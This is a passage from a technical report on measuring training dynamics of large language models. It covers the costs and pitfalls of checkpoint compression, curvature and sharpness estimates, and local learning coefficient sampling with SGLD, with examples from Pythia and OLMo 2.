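The ratio is lower on the PanGu-π models partly because their weights took up only 2 bytes each before compression. If a ratio of 25 held at a trillion parameters, the reference run's full saves would shrink from 14 PB to 0.56 PB, which is less than the weights alone would take up with lossless compression.

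It is less clear how well training resumes from compressed checkpoints. Peng and colleagues warn that resuming from heavily pruned checkpoints like ExCP's can make the loss jump, and that recovery can take hundreds or thousands of steps. When Li and colleagues interrupted their Pythia run every 5,000 steps and resumed from compressed checkpoints, their loss curve showed only a small rise.

### Does a lossy save keep the structure researchers want to measure?

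Nobody seems to have tested whether these methods preserve curvature, degeneracy or the structure in small weights. Li and colleagues checked training loss and benchmark scores, and Peng and colleagues checked loss and the average error in the restored values. These tests are sensible for crash recovery, but statistics computed from a checkpoint that passes them can still be misleading.

Suppose compression moves the weights from *w* to *w* + *δ*. For a small *δ*, the loss changes by about *g*·*δ* + ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, where *g* is the gradient and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss hardly changes, *δ* is probably small along the steep directions, but it could still be large along the flat ones, which matter most for degeneracy. A small change in loss also doesn't guarantee that the Hessian is the same at *w* + *δ* as at *w*.

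Compression probably affects some statistics less than others. An LLC estimate averages over many points near the checkpoint, so it may barely change if compression moves the weights much less than the sampling does. The largest curvatures may also change little, since they depend on directions that strongly affect the loss. Effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions that a matrix uses, is more likely to be distorted because rounding errors can be larger than the signal in the weakest directions.

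ExCP could also create false stage boundaries. It compares each new save with the restored version of the previous one, so a weight that drifts slowly keeps its old value until the accumulated change passes the threshold, and then jumps. If many weights jumped at about the same time, a gradual change in the model would look abrupt. The threshold also depends on recent gradients, so the amount of detail lost varies over the run, which could produce a false trend.

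Researchers could check all this with little compute by compressing and restoring several neighbouring checkpoints of a small model, computing the statistic on both versions, and seeing whether the error is small compared with the real change between checkpoints. Until someone does, a developer with enough disks has little reason to risk lossy compression. Losslessly compressed weights for the reference run would fill less than half a percent of storage like Meta's.

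Even an uncompressed 2-byte save is a rounded copy of the weights that Adam updates. Adjacent bfloat16 values differ by roughly 0.4 to 0.8%, so many small updates don't show up in the save. This is why only 15% of GPT-2 Medium's weights appeared to change in one step. Rounding matters less for saves 1,000 steps apart, but anyone studying weight changes over a few steps would need the 4-byte copy, which takes 4 TB per save.

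### Keeping less, or repeating part of the run

The easiest way to save space is to drop the optimizer state, which cuts each checkpoint from 14 TB to 2 TB. Researchers can still compute the loss, ordinary curvature, the LLC, attention patterns and anything else that depends only on the weights and a probe dataset. They lose statistics that depend on the optimizer's next update, such as critical sharpness, which is based on how far the model can move along the current update direction before the loss rises. The dropped state includes Adam's running averages, which help determine that direction. Researchers could only approximate these averages, by computing gradients on many batches with the weights held fixed.

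A developer could instead save only some layers at each checkpoint. *LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for fine-tuning and other training after pretraining. At every step, it measures how much each layer has changed relative to the size of its weights. It saves a layer once the accumulated change passes about 0.1%, or after 1,000 steps at the latest. This cut total checkpoint data by a factor of up to 22.6. After a crash, it combines the latest copy of each layer, and the loss then stays within 0.54% of its value in an uninterrupted run.

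The combined model is good enough to continue training from, but its layers come from different steps, so it never existed during the run. It is therefore a poor basis for statistics on the whole model, including loss, curvature and the LLC. For example, the induction circuit spans two layers. If one layer came from before the circuit formed and the other from after, researchers using the combined model would misdate the circuit. Statistics on a single layer's weights, such as their size or effective rank, remain valid if researchers record when the software saved that layer.

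Saving the same few layers every time avoids mixing layers from different dates, but it limits what researchers can study. With only the output layer, they could look for the fading token patterns that He and colleagues found in Pythia, but they couldn't run the model. With the first ten layers, they could study attention in those layers but not the model's predictions.

Computing the statistics and then deleting the checkpoint takes up almost no space, but researchers have to choose every statistic and probe dataset in advance. They can't later check a strange result, which could come from a faulty checkpoint like the one in Pythia-1B, or apply methods invented afterward. Wang, Baker and colleagues discovered the spacing fin by returning to a model that others had already studied. Storing the model's activations on the probe dataset would allow more analyses later, but it doesn't necessarily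 take less space than storing the weights. A trillion-parameter model with 100 layers might produce about 29,000 numbers per token in each layer. At 2 bytes each, a million tokens would take up nearly 6 TB.

The last option is to keep full saves far apart and retrain the stretches between them when needed. Full saves every 10,000 steps would take 1.4 PB for the reference run. Researchers could resume from one of them, feed the model the same batches in the same order, and save as often as they liked. If the rerun is exact, they can compute any statistic they want from it, but they first have to suspect that a stretch is worth rerunning.

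To repeat part of a training run exactly, researchers must restore the weights, optimizer state, random number generator, learning-rate schedule and data loader's position, and repeat any changes that engineers made during the original run. Starting from a lossy save would make an exact repeat impossible. Wan and colleagues report that when ByteDance resumed a 175-billion-parameter production run on the same arrangement of GPUs, the loss matched exactly. In tests on a 13-billion-parameter model with a different arrangement, the loss curve continued smoothly, which is weaker evidence than an exact match. A different arrangement can change the order in which numbers are added, which changes how the sums are rounded, and these small differences can grow during training. A team repeating part of a run would probably have fewer GPUs than the original, so it should check whether the repeat matches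 the next stored save.

Repeating part of the run also takes a lot of computing time. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so 1,000 steps of the reference run take about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. At 400 trillion operations per second, a realistic speed for an H100 GPU in a large run, that is roughly 83,000 GPU-hours. If the stretch of interest comes just before the next full save, the team may have to repeat nearly 10,000 steps to reach it. Saving twenty extra copies of the weights during the original run would have taken only 40 TB. For most of training, storing more checkpoints is probably the better choice.

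Rerunning training makes more sense at the very beginning. A developer that kept the starting weights and the data order can rerun the first 1,000 steps without any other checkpoint, using a thousandth of the full run's compute. This would recover the early period that most public suites missed, and the developer could save a checkpoint at every step if necessary.

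## What does it cost to measure curvature on a large model?

Curvature describes how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from their current values. The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, or 10²⁴ entries for the reference model, so researchers estimate its eigenvalues without ever writing it out. Each eigenvalue is the curvature along one direction in weight space, called an eigenvector. The largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the steepest direction and is called the sharpness.

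Sharpness limits how large a step training can take. In a valley with curvature λ, a step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom than it started. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a 2021 finding that networks trained on the whole dataset at every step tend to get sharper until λ_max reaches about 2/η, then stay near that value, a state called the edge of stability.

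Adam needs an adjusted measure of curvature because it divides each weight's update by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. If *P* is the diagonal matrix of these estimates, the relevant curvature is that of the preconditioned Hessian, *P*^(−1/2) *H* *P*^(−1/2). Adam's momentum, at its usual setting of 0.9, also raises the stability limit on curvature from 2/η to about 38/η.

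### Estimating sharpness from the Hessian

The standard methods only need to multiply the Hessian by a vector *v*, which shows how the gradient changes as the weights move along *v*. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) gives the usual method, which is to compute the gradient, take its dot product with *v*, and differentiate the result.

Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by the Hessian, rescales it to length one and repeats. The vector's component along the direction of greatest curvature grows fastest, so the vector gradually turns towards that direction. If the second-largest eigenvalue is 95% of the largest, shrinking the error by a factor of 100 takes about 90 multiplications. Power iteration finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which may be negative. This is a risk with Adam. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez,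 Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model with several batch sizes. With the largest batch size, the biggest negative eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian were well above the positive ones in absolute value.

The Lanczos method makes better use of the same products. It makes each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones and records the results in a small matrix, whose extreme eigenvalues approximate those of the Hessian. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, used up to 100 products per estimate and found that about 500 training samples were enough for a stable result. But rounding errors gradually make the vectors less perpendicular, and the method then produces false copies of eigenvalues it has already found. Meterez and colleagues lost accuracy after about 100 products at any numerical precision. They avoided this by storing every vector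 and repeatedly making the vectors perpendicular again. To estimate most of the spectrum rather than just its top, they used 1,200 products, each over 10 million tokens. The stored vectors for one checkpoint took up about 750 GB, spread across 16 H100 GPUs. A single such vector for the reference model would take up 4 TB.

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) call direct measurement of sharpness prohibitive for large language models. They say that the solvers it requires can need hundreds of iterations and may still fail to converge, and that fast attention kernels, the GPU programs that large runs depend on, typically can't compute second derivatives.

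The kernel problem has since become less serious. *FlashBoB* (Givans, Crawshaw and Liu, 2026) introduced an attention kernel that computes exact second derivatives without storing a value for every pair of tokens. On one attention layer and one A100 GPU, it handled sequences of 262,144 tokens, while ordinary automatic differentiation ran out of memory at 8,192. Across ten complete models, steps that use second derivatives ran 1.6 to 3.8 times faster than with the best exact alternative.

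Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, approximate each Hessian-vector product using only ordinary gradients. They compute two gradients, one with the weights moved slightly forward along *v* and one with them moved slightly backward, and divide the difference by the distance between the two points. This works on models whose weights are split across many GPUs. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a product over 64 sequences of 1,024 tokens took 9.4 seconds on eight GPUs, so 100 products would take about 16 minutes. They also ran the Lanczos method on a 120-billion-parameter model, although with only ten products and sequences of 64 tokens. The method is sensitive to the step size. On Pythia-160M, the largest eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest of the spectrum for steps between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, but not at 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻².

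Sharpness can be measured directly at scale, and the compute required depends mainly on how many tokens each Hessian-vector product covers. Using few tokens introduces a bias. Cai and colleagues show that the lowest eigenvalue of a single batch's Hessian is lower on average than that of the full Hessian, because the most extreme direction partly fits noise specific to that batch. By the same argument, the largest eigenvalue comes out too high. They reduce the bias by using new batches as the power iteration proceeds.

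### Critical sharpness

Kalra and colleagues measure something simpler: how far the model could move along its next update before the loss went up. Let θ be the current weights and Δθ the optimizer's update direction, before multiplication by the learning rate. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest η > 0 for which

L(θ − ηΔθ) > L(θ),

and critical sharpness is λ_c = 2/η_c. Training has already computed the direction, so finding η_c only takes forward passes, in which the model makes predictions and the software calculates the loss.

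The search begins from the previous estimate of η_c. If a step of that size lowers the loss, the software doubles the step until the loss rises above its current value. If the step raises the loss, the software halves it until the loss falls below that value. The upper end of the resulting range is twice the lower end. A binary search then repeatedly tests the midpoint and keeps the half that contains the crossing, until the ends are within 1/16 of each other. The new estimate is the midpoint of the final range.

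Suppose that a step of size η changes the loss by −0.7η + 50η², so the true critical learning rate is 0.014, and that the previous estimate was 0.01.

| Forward pass | Step size tried | Change in loss | Range for η_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | −0.0020 | Above 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.02 | +0.0060 | 0.01–0.02 |
| 3 | 0.015 | +0.0008 | 0.01–0.015 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | −0.0009 | 0.0125–0.015 |
| 5 | 0.01375 | −0.0002 | 0.01375–0.015 |
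| 6 | 0.014375 | +0.0003 | 0.01375–0.014375 |

The estimate is 0.01406, which gives a critical sharpness of 142; the true value is 143. Kalra and colleagues usually needed five or six passes. The first reading of a run can take more because there is no earlier estimate to start from. They cap the doubling or halving at 40 rounds. All the passes must use the same batch, because the differences in loss near the end of the search are much smaller than the differences between batches.

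Critical sharpness is related to the Hessian's eigenvalues. If the loss is roughly quadratic along the update, then

L(θ − ηΔθ) ≈ L(θ) − η Δθᵀ*g* + ½η² Δθᵀ*H*Δθ,

where *g* is the gradient. The right-hand side exceeds L(θ) once η is greater than 2Δθᵀ*g* / Δθᵀ*H*Δθ, so critical sharpness is approximately Δθᵀ*H*Δθ / Δθᵀ*g*. For plain gradient descent, Δθ is the gradient itself, and this becomes an average of the eigenvalues:

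λ_c ≈ Σ *c*ᵢ²λᵢ / Σ *c*ᵢ²,

where *c*ᵢ is the component of the gradient along the *i*th eigenvector. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and the gradient's components along these directions are 1 and 3. Critical sharpness is then (1 × 100 + 9 × 1)/10 = 10.9, although λ_max is 100. It reaches λ_max only if the gradient points entirely along the steepest direction. For Adam, the same formula holds approximately, with the preconditioned Hessian and a rescaled gradient.

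Critical sharpness tracked sharpness fairly well. In a GPT-style model with about 100 million parameters, both fell while the learning rate warmed up, levelled off while it was constant and rose when it was lowered. They differed more in small image classifiers that trained on the whole dataset at every step. Sharpness rose gradually from the start, while critical sharpness stayed almost constant for a while and then jumped to the edge of stability.

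### Results on OLMo 2

Kalra and colleagues then measured critical sharpness on public checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. The checkpoints covered 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion tokens of mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data such as academic papers, instructions and mathematics. Critical sharpness fell quickly early in pretraining, then rose for the rest of it and through mid-training, which they followed in three runs.

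They expected the learning rate alone to produce this rise. OLMo 2's learning rate increases for 2,000 steps, declines for the rest of pretraining, and falls to zero in mid-training. As it falls, the edge of stability moves up, so the model can get sharper. The measurements are convincing evidence that sharpening happens in a model of this size, but they don't show that the model was reorganising itself.

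One result from the same checkpoints suggests that critical sharpness can miss a large change in behaviour. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, jumped from 25% to 58% at the checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Kalra and colleagues describe only a continual rise in critical sharpness over this phase. The jump isn't necessarily a new stage, because it may partly reflect the model learning how to present its answers, but a developer would still want to know about it.

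A variant called relative critical sharpness might be more sensitive to particular abilities. It takes the update direction from one dataset and measures how far the model can move in that direction before the loss on another dataset rises. Kalra and colleagues used it to choose how much ordinary pretraining data to mix with mathematics during further training. When the mix was mostly mathematics, relative critical sharpness on the pretraining data was about ten times as high as on the other tasks, so even a small step could damage what the model already knew. The measurements suggested a mix with about 70% pretraining data, but in training runs of 1 billion tokens, about 60% gave the best compromise between mathematics and general knowledge.

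### The cost on the reference run

A forward pass takes about a third of the computation of a training step, so a reading that uses six passes takes as much as two steps. On the reference run, a reading on a full batch of 20 million tokens would take roughly 170 GPU-hours. One reading every 1,000 steps would add 0.2% to the computation used for training.

For an old checkpoint saved with its optimizer state, the only extra computation is one new gradient. OLMo 2's public checkpoints lack the original optimizer states, so Kalra and colleagues first spent 100 steps rebuilding Adam's running averages. They then measured η_c at each of the next 100 steps and averaged the results. With six passes per search, each checkpoint took about as much computation as 400 training steps. This was practical because they used batches of only 65,000 tokens, about a sixtieth of the batch size used to train OLMo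 2.

The table estimates how much computation these procedures would take on the reference run. It counts a Hessian-vector product as two gradient computations and leaves out the time to load each checkpoint.

| Method | Tokens per batch or product | Cost in training steps | Added cost at every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical sharpness, during training | 20M | 2 | 0.2% |
| Critical sharpness, save with optimizer state | 20M | 3 | 0.3% |
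| Critical sharpness, weights only, as in Kalra and colleagues | 65,000 | 1.3 | 0.13% |
| The same, with full batches | 20M | 400 | 40% |
| Lanczos, 100 products | 2M | 20 | 2% |
| Lanczos, 100 products | 20M | 200 | 20% |
| Lanczos, 1,200 products, as in Meterez and colleagues | 10M | 1,200 | 120% |

Small batches reduce compute enough to make measuring old checkpoints practical, but they change what the statistic measures. A small batch gives a noisier update direction, which generally points along different eigenvectors, and it moves the edge of stability. Kalra and colleagues argue that they can still see the upward trend. Because of these differences, though, a developer shouldn't plot small-batch readings from old checkpoints and full-batch readings from the live run as one curve.

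Loading the reference model also ties up hardware. Its weights and optimizer state would fill at least 175 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the computation. Measuring curvature during training avoids this because the model is already loaded.

### Can curvature locate developmental stages?

The most direct evidence comes from small models whose stages researchers had already identified with the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues computed λ_max and the trace of the Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) for their regression transformer. These statistics showed only one of the four stage boundaries, and curvature fell during part of the second stage while the LLC was still rising. This is probably because a few very steep directions dominate both statistics, whereas the LLC depends heavily on the flat ones.

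Curvature did somewhat better on the 3-million-parameter language model. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) estimated the Hessian's trace by averaging *v*ᵀ*Hv* over 50 random vectors of ones and minus ones. The trace showed the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but did not show the one at step 6,500, where the previous-token heads began to form. Computing the trace for each attention head partly distinguished the previous-token heads from the others, but the curves were noisy and their turning points were often unclear. The Hessian's rank, roughly the number of directions with appreciable curvature, was even less useful because it depended on an arbitrary threshold.

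Nobody appears to have run this test on critical sharpness, and there are reasons to expect it to do worse than the trace. Critical sharpness measures curvature only along the update direction, so a circuit forming in a few heads would barely affect it unless those heads contributed much of the update. It can also change while the Hessian stays the same. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, swapping the gradient's components from 1 and 3 to 3 and 1 raises critical sharpness from 10.9 to 90.1. The sudden jump in the image classifiers probably had a similar cause, since λ_max was rising gradually at the time.

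The training recipe also affects all measures of sharpness. Cai and colleagues examined over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs of models with 43 to 787 million parameters, and found that many were close to the edge of stability. When the learning rate dropped abruptly, the models moved away from the edge. In some runs they later sharpened until they reached it again, but after a larger drop they never did. On a plot of sharpness, moving away from the edge and then returning would look like a stage with a clear beginning and end, even though a change in the learning rate triggered it.

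Batch size has a similar effect. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models of 93 and 170 million parameters. Sharpness jumped at the first update and then fell steeply early in training. After that, it depended largely on gradient noise, and runs with batches of 0.49 million tokens settled in flatter regions than runs with 7.8 million. Increasing the batch size partway through a run, as many developers do, should therefore change the curvature. Cai and colleagues found that small-batch runs weren't at the edge of stability. Meterez and colleagues, who varied both batch size and learning rate, concluded instead that these runs sit at a different edge, which gradient noise creates. On either account, sharpness depends heavily on settings the developer chose.

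Individual neurons can also distort the measurement. In Meterez and colleagues' large-batch run, the most extreme eigenvalues of the preconditioned Hessian came almost entirely from one set of weights in the feed-forward blocks. They suspect the cause is neurons that rarely activate. Such neurons have tiny gradients, so Adam divides by a number close to zero and the preconditioned curvature becomes enormous. A spike in λ_max could therefore mean only that a few neurons had almost stopped activating.

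Looking only at stretches with a constant learning rate and batch size removes the effects of the schedule, but once a model reaches the edge of stability, its sharpness still hovers near the limit whatever the model is learning. Sharpness is probably most informative before the model first reaches the edge, which is also when the early stages occur and when even spacing leaves the fewest checkpoints.

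A developer who sees a turn later in the run can test whether the learning rate schedule caused it by training a smaller model twice, once with the original schedule and once with the learning rate held constant over the same part of training. If the turn appears only with the original schedule, it probably doesn't mark a stage boundary.

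## Can degeneracy be estimated at a billion parameters, and what does the estimate mean?

Researchers have estimated the LLC for models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and the computation would take a manageable amount of compute even on the reference run. It is much less certain what the estimates measure at that size. The sampling method is not guaranteed to work on neural networks, and in Pythia-1B it moved the weights by several times their typical size.

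### What the LLC measures

The LLC describes how quickly the set of acceptable weights around a checkpoint shrinks as one tolerates less damage to the loss. Suppose the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss. Let *K* be the rise in loss caused by moving the weights, and let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings for which *K* is below ε. As ε approaches zero,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1).

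The exponent λ is the LLC. The constant *c* and the whole number *m* matter less, because the power of ε dominates when ε is small.

Suppose a model has two weights, *u* and *v*, each between −1 and 1. If *K* = *u*² + *v*², both weights matter separately. The settings with *K* below a tolerance ε of 0.01 form a disc with an area of 0.031, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the area 100 times smaller. The area is proportional to ε, so the LLC is 1. If *K* = (*u* + *v*)² instead, the data constrain only the sum of the weights, so raising *u* and lowering *v* by the same amount changes nothing. The same tolerance of 0.01 now gives a diagonal strip with an area of 0.39, and making ε 100 times smaller makes the area only about 10 times smaller. The area is roughly proportional to the square root of ε, so the LLC is ½.

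In simple cases like these, each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the LLC, each in which it rises as the fourth power adds ¼, and each free direction adds nothing. The LLC of a model with *d* weights is therefore at most *d*/2, or 500 billion for the reference model. Steepness does not affect the LLC, so multiplying *K* = (*u* + *v*)² by 100 makes the curvature 100 times as high but leaves the LLC at ½.

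### The estimator and its settings

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a language model. Researchers instead sample weight settings near the checkpoint and measure how much worse they are on average:

LLC estimate = *n*β × (average loss of the samples − loss at the checkpoint).

The samples should come from a distribution with density proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*(*w*) − ½γ‖*w* − *w*\*‖²), where *L* is the loss, *w*\* is the checkpoint, *n* is the number of data points and β is the inverse temperature. Raising *n*β favours samples with lower loss. The localization strength, γ, keeps the samples close to the checkpoint.

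To see how this recovers the LLC, consider one direction with curvature μ. The samples along it follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(*n*βμ + γ), so the direction contributes

½ × *n*βμ / (*n*βμ + γ)

to the estimate. This approaches ½ when *n*βμ is much larger than γ and is zero for a flat direction. The loss (*u* + *v*)² has a curvature of 4 in its steep direction. With *n*β = 30 and γ = 1, the estimate is 0.496, close to the true value. With *n*β = 30 and γ = 300, it is only 0.14.

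Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) used those last settings on Pythia in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. At these values, a direction contributes at least half of its full amount only if its curvature is 10 or more. So in practice the estimate is a soft count of directions steeper than about γ/*n*β, and changing the settings changes the count. The theoretically recommended value is β = 1/log *n*, but Urdshals and colleagues couldn't get stable estimates with it.

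The usual way to draw the samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles training with added noise:

1. Start from the checkpoint's weights, *w*\*.
2. Draw a batch of text, record the loss and compute the gradient, *g*.
3. Change the weights by −(η/2)[*n*β*g* + γ(*w* − *w*\*)] + √η ξ, where η is the step size and ξ is a fresh random number for each weight.
4. Repeat for a set number of steps. This sequence is called a chain, and researchers usually discard its early steps.
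5. Average the recorded losses over the remaining steps and over several chains, subtract the checkpoint's loss, and multiply by *n*β.

The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. Many researchers also adjust the step size for each weight, as Adam does. This variant is called RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD.

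### The cost on the reference run

Each SGLD step computes one gradient, so it takes about as much computation as training on the same number of tokens. For the 3-million-parameter language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps, with 100 sequences per batch. If each sequence has 1,024 tokens, that is 410 million tokens per checkpoint. That length is consistent with the training run, which used about 100,000 tokens per step. The total is also consistent with the reported GPU time, since 500 estimates would process about 40 times as many tokens as training did.

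Applying this protocol to 1,000 checkpoints of the reference run would use 410 billion tokens, or about 2% of the training computation. As long as the chains stay the same length, this percentage doesn't depend on the size of the model, because a bigger model needs more computation per token in both training and sampling.

Urdshals and colleagues used much less data. For models with at least 1 billion parameters, they ran four chains of 100 steps, with 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens per batch, for a total of 26 million tokens. One such estimate on the reference model would take less computation than a full-batch reading of critical sharpness. The table assumes the same GPU speed as the earlier estimates, 400 trillion operations per second.

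| Protocol | Tokens per estimate | GPU-hours per estimate | 1,000 estimates, as a share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | 410M | 1,700 | 2% |
| Urdshals and colleagues, 100 steps | 26M | 110 | 0.13% |
| The same, with 200 steps | 52M | 220 | 0.26% |
| The same, with 16,000 steps | 4.2B | 17,500 | 21% |

Actual estimates may run more slowly. One estimate for Pythia-6.9B took 3.5 hours on an H200 GPU, running at about a fifth of the assumed speed. At the same efficiency, an estimate for the reference model would take around 500 GPU-hours. Preconditioned SGLD also has to keep the current weights, the checkpoint's weights, the gradient and a running average of squared gradients in memory. At 4 bytes per value, these would fill 200 GPUs with 80 GB each.

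It is unclear whether larger models need longer chains. Urdshals and colleagues halved the number of steps for their larger models, from 200 to 100, but they also reduced the step size from 10⁻³ for Pythia-14M to 3 × 10⁻⁶ for Pythia-6.9B. In plain SGLD, the distance that noise moves each weight grows with the square root of the product of the step size and the number of steps, so these changes would shorten that distance about 26-fold. Preconditioning rescales the steps, so the true factor is unknown, but the chains for the largest model probably explored less, which makes the choice of 100 steps weak evidence that 100 are enough.

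*Towards Spectroscopy* used far longer chains to measure susceptibilities, a related quantity. It took 100 samples per chain, with 55 steps between samples for Pythia-14M, 200 for Pythia-70M, and 160 for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. Chains for the two largest models therefore ran for 16,000 steps, as shown in the table's last row. The number of steps didn't rise between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters, which is mildly encouraging, but that range is small compared with the gap between 1.4 billion and a trillion.

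### Susceptibilities

An LLC estimate is a single number, so it can't show what the model has learned. Susceptibilities measure how each component of a model, such as an attention head, would respond if a particular token in a particular context became slightly more common in the data. Wang, Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to find the spacing fin.

Researchers again sample weights near the checkpoint. For a head *C* and a token *y* in context *x*, the susceptibility is

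χ = −Cov[φ_*C*, ℓ_*xy* − *L*],

where φ_*C* is the rise in overall loss when only the head's weights move, ℓ_*xy* is the loss on that token, and *L* is the average loss. If the changes to a head that damage the model overall do even more damage to its prediction of that token, the susceptibility is negative. Each token gets one number per head, and tokens with similar sets of numbers probably depend on similar mechanisms.

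In Pythia-14M, *Towards Spectroscopy* grouped 780,000 tokens in context into 510 clusters. Asterisks for multiplication and asterisks for text formatting fell into different clusters, while different variable names after a multiplication sign fell into the same one. About half of the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, which look for recurring patterns in a model's internal activity. The clusters give much more specific information than an LLC estimate, and could help a developer work out what changed between two checkpoints.

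It also takes much more compute. Each sample requires a gradient and the loss on every token of interest, and researchers need measurements for every head. The experiments used 16 to 40 H200 GPUs for up to five days per model, so Pythia-1.4B took at most 4,800 GPU-hours. If compute grew in proportion to parameter count, one checkpoint of the reference model could take up to 3.4 million GPU-hours, or 4% of the training run. A developer could do that for a few checkpoints but not for a thousand. The method also found fewer clusters in larger models, between 241 and 358. The paper suggests this may be partly because sampling is harder with more weights.

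Timaeus, the research organisation that employs most of the researchers behind these two studies, has said that scaling removed its main concerns about tractability. The compute needed for LLC estimates supports that statement up to 6.9 billion parameters, and probably well beyond, but the compute needed to measure susceptibilities throughout a frontier run does not. Being able to compute an estimate also doesn't show that it is correct.

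### Tests against known answers

No one has proved that SGLD samples correctly from a neural network. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance in weight space, and that degenerate models can violate this assumption. They therefore tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have derived the exact LLC. The layers of these networks only multiply their input by matrices, so the whole network is equivalent to a single matrix, but many combinations of layers produce the same one.

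The test ran five samplers on networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters. Each sampler could estimate the LLC correctly on average at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD's chains diverged at the step sizes where its average error was near zero. Two adaptive versions, including RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by their true LLC. RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD also failed obviously when the step size was too large, producing huge estimates or numerical errors. Plain SGLD sometimes gave plausible but wrong values when Hitchcock and Hoogland tried it on a small language model.

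These results are a good reason to use preconditioned SGLD. They are weaker evidence about the accuracy of estimates for language models, which have non-linear layers and whose checkpoints aren't at an exact minimum of the loss. Also, all the networks with 100,000 parameters or more were set to their most degenerate solutions. For other solutions, the exact LLC was too hard to compute beyond about 10,000 parameters.

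In those smaller networks, the error depended on the degeneracy. Plain SGLD's estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions but accurate at less degenerate ones, where the adaptive samplers' estimates were too high. Because degeneracy changes during training, the sampler's error can change too, even if researchers keep every setting the same. That could exaggerate or hide the changes in the LLC that researchers use to detect stages.

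### Does the LLC predict how far a model can be compressed?

Urdshals and colleagues looked for indirect confirmation in Pythia. A model with a lower LLC has more room around its weights, so rounding them coarsely should do less damage. The team derived a rough formula for the number of bits needed per weight:

bits ≈ (λ/*d*) log₂(1/ε),

where *d* is the number of weights and ε is the tolerated rise in loss. They then rounded the weights of Pythia checkpoints to a limited number of evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss to 0.5 nats.

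Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of at least 0.98 for the straight-line fits. The result held across several models up to Pythia-6.9B. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and the comparison covers only steps 2,000 to 90,000. Urdshals and colleagues dropped later checkpoints because the original training runs seemed unstable. The comparison also misses much of Pythia's early development, which happens before step 2,000.

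A high R² is also easy to get when two quantities both rise steadily. The estimated LLC increased with the training step, and plots of the number of values against the step looked much like plots against the LLC. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the LLC predicts compressibility better than training time does. A more convincing test would compare models with the same amount of training but different LLCs, or check whether the LLC and compressibility deviate from their trends at the same checkpoints.

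The formula also matches the numbers poorly. It makes the number of bits linear in the LLC, whereas the straight lines fit the number of values, which doubles with each extra bit. The two relationships are hard to tell apart over a short range. But the LLC estimates were only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of parameters, so the formula gives far less than a thousandth of a bit per weight. Urdshals and colleagues call such estimates unrealistic and say they depend on the inverse temperature in ways nobody fully understands. They recommend comparing only checkpoints of a single model, with identical settings.

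Other kinds of compression gave weaker support. When the team approximated weight matrices with smaller ones, models with higher LLCs were mostly harder to compress, but the relationship flattened late in training for Pythia-6.9B. Results with random noise of a fixed size were less clear, probably because the weights change size during training. Removing attention heads at random produced curves too uneven to compare.

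For stage detection, the shape of the LLC curve may matter more than these correlations. In every model larger than Pythia-70M, the estimate rose smoothly with training, without the plateaus that marked the stage boundaries in the small language model. Plateaus might still have occurred before step 2,000 or between the selected checkpoints.

### How far do the samples move?

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) checked whether the samples stay near the checkpoint. They used Pythia-1B and a task in which the model has to predict the right closing bracket in a nested sequence with four types of bracket.

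They ran plain SGLD chains of 160 steps at four checkpoints, on five individual components and on the full model. They counted a sample as local only if the model's predictions stayed almost unchanged, with limits including a change in loss of at most 0.1 nats. The table gives the median distance moved by the end of a chain, relative to the typical size of a weight, and the loss from sampling the full model at the final checkpoint. Before sampling, that model's loss on the task was 1.38.

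| *n*β | Localization, γ | Step size | Distance moved | Full-model loss | Chains still local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.77 | 0.012–0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 | 10.56 | 0 of 48 |
| 636 | 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 | 0.81 | 0 of 48 |
| 636 | 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 6.9 | 3.42 | 0 of 48 |
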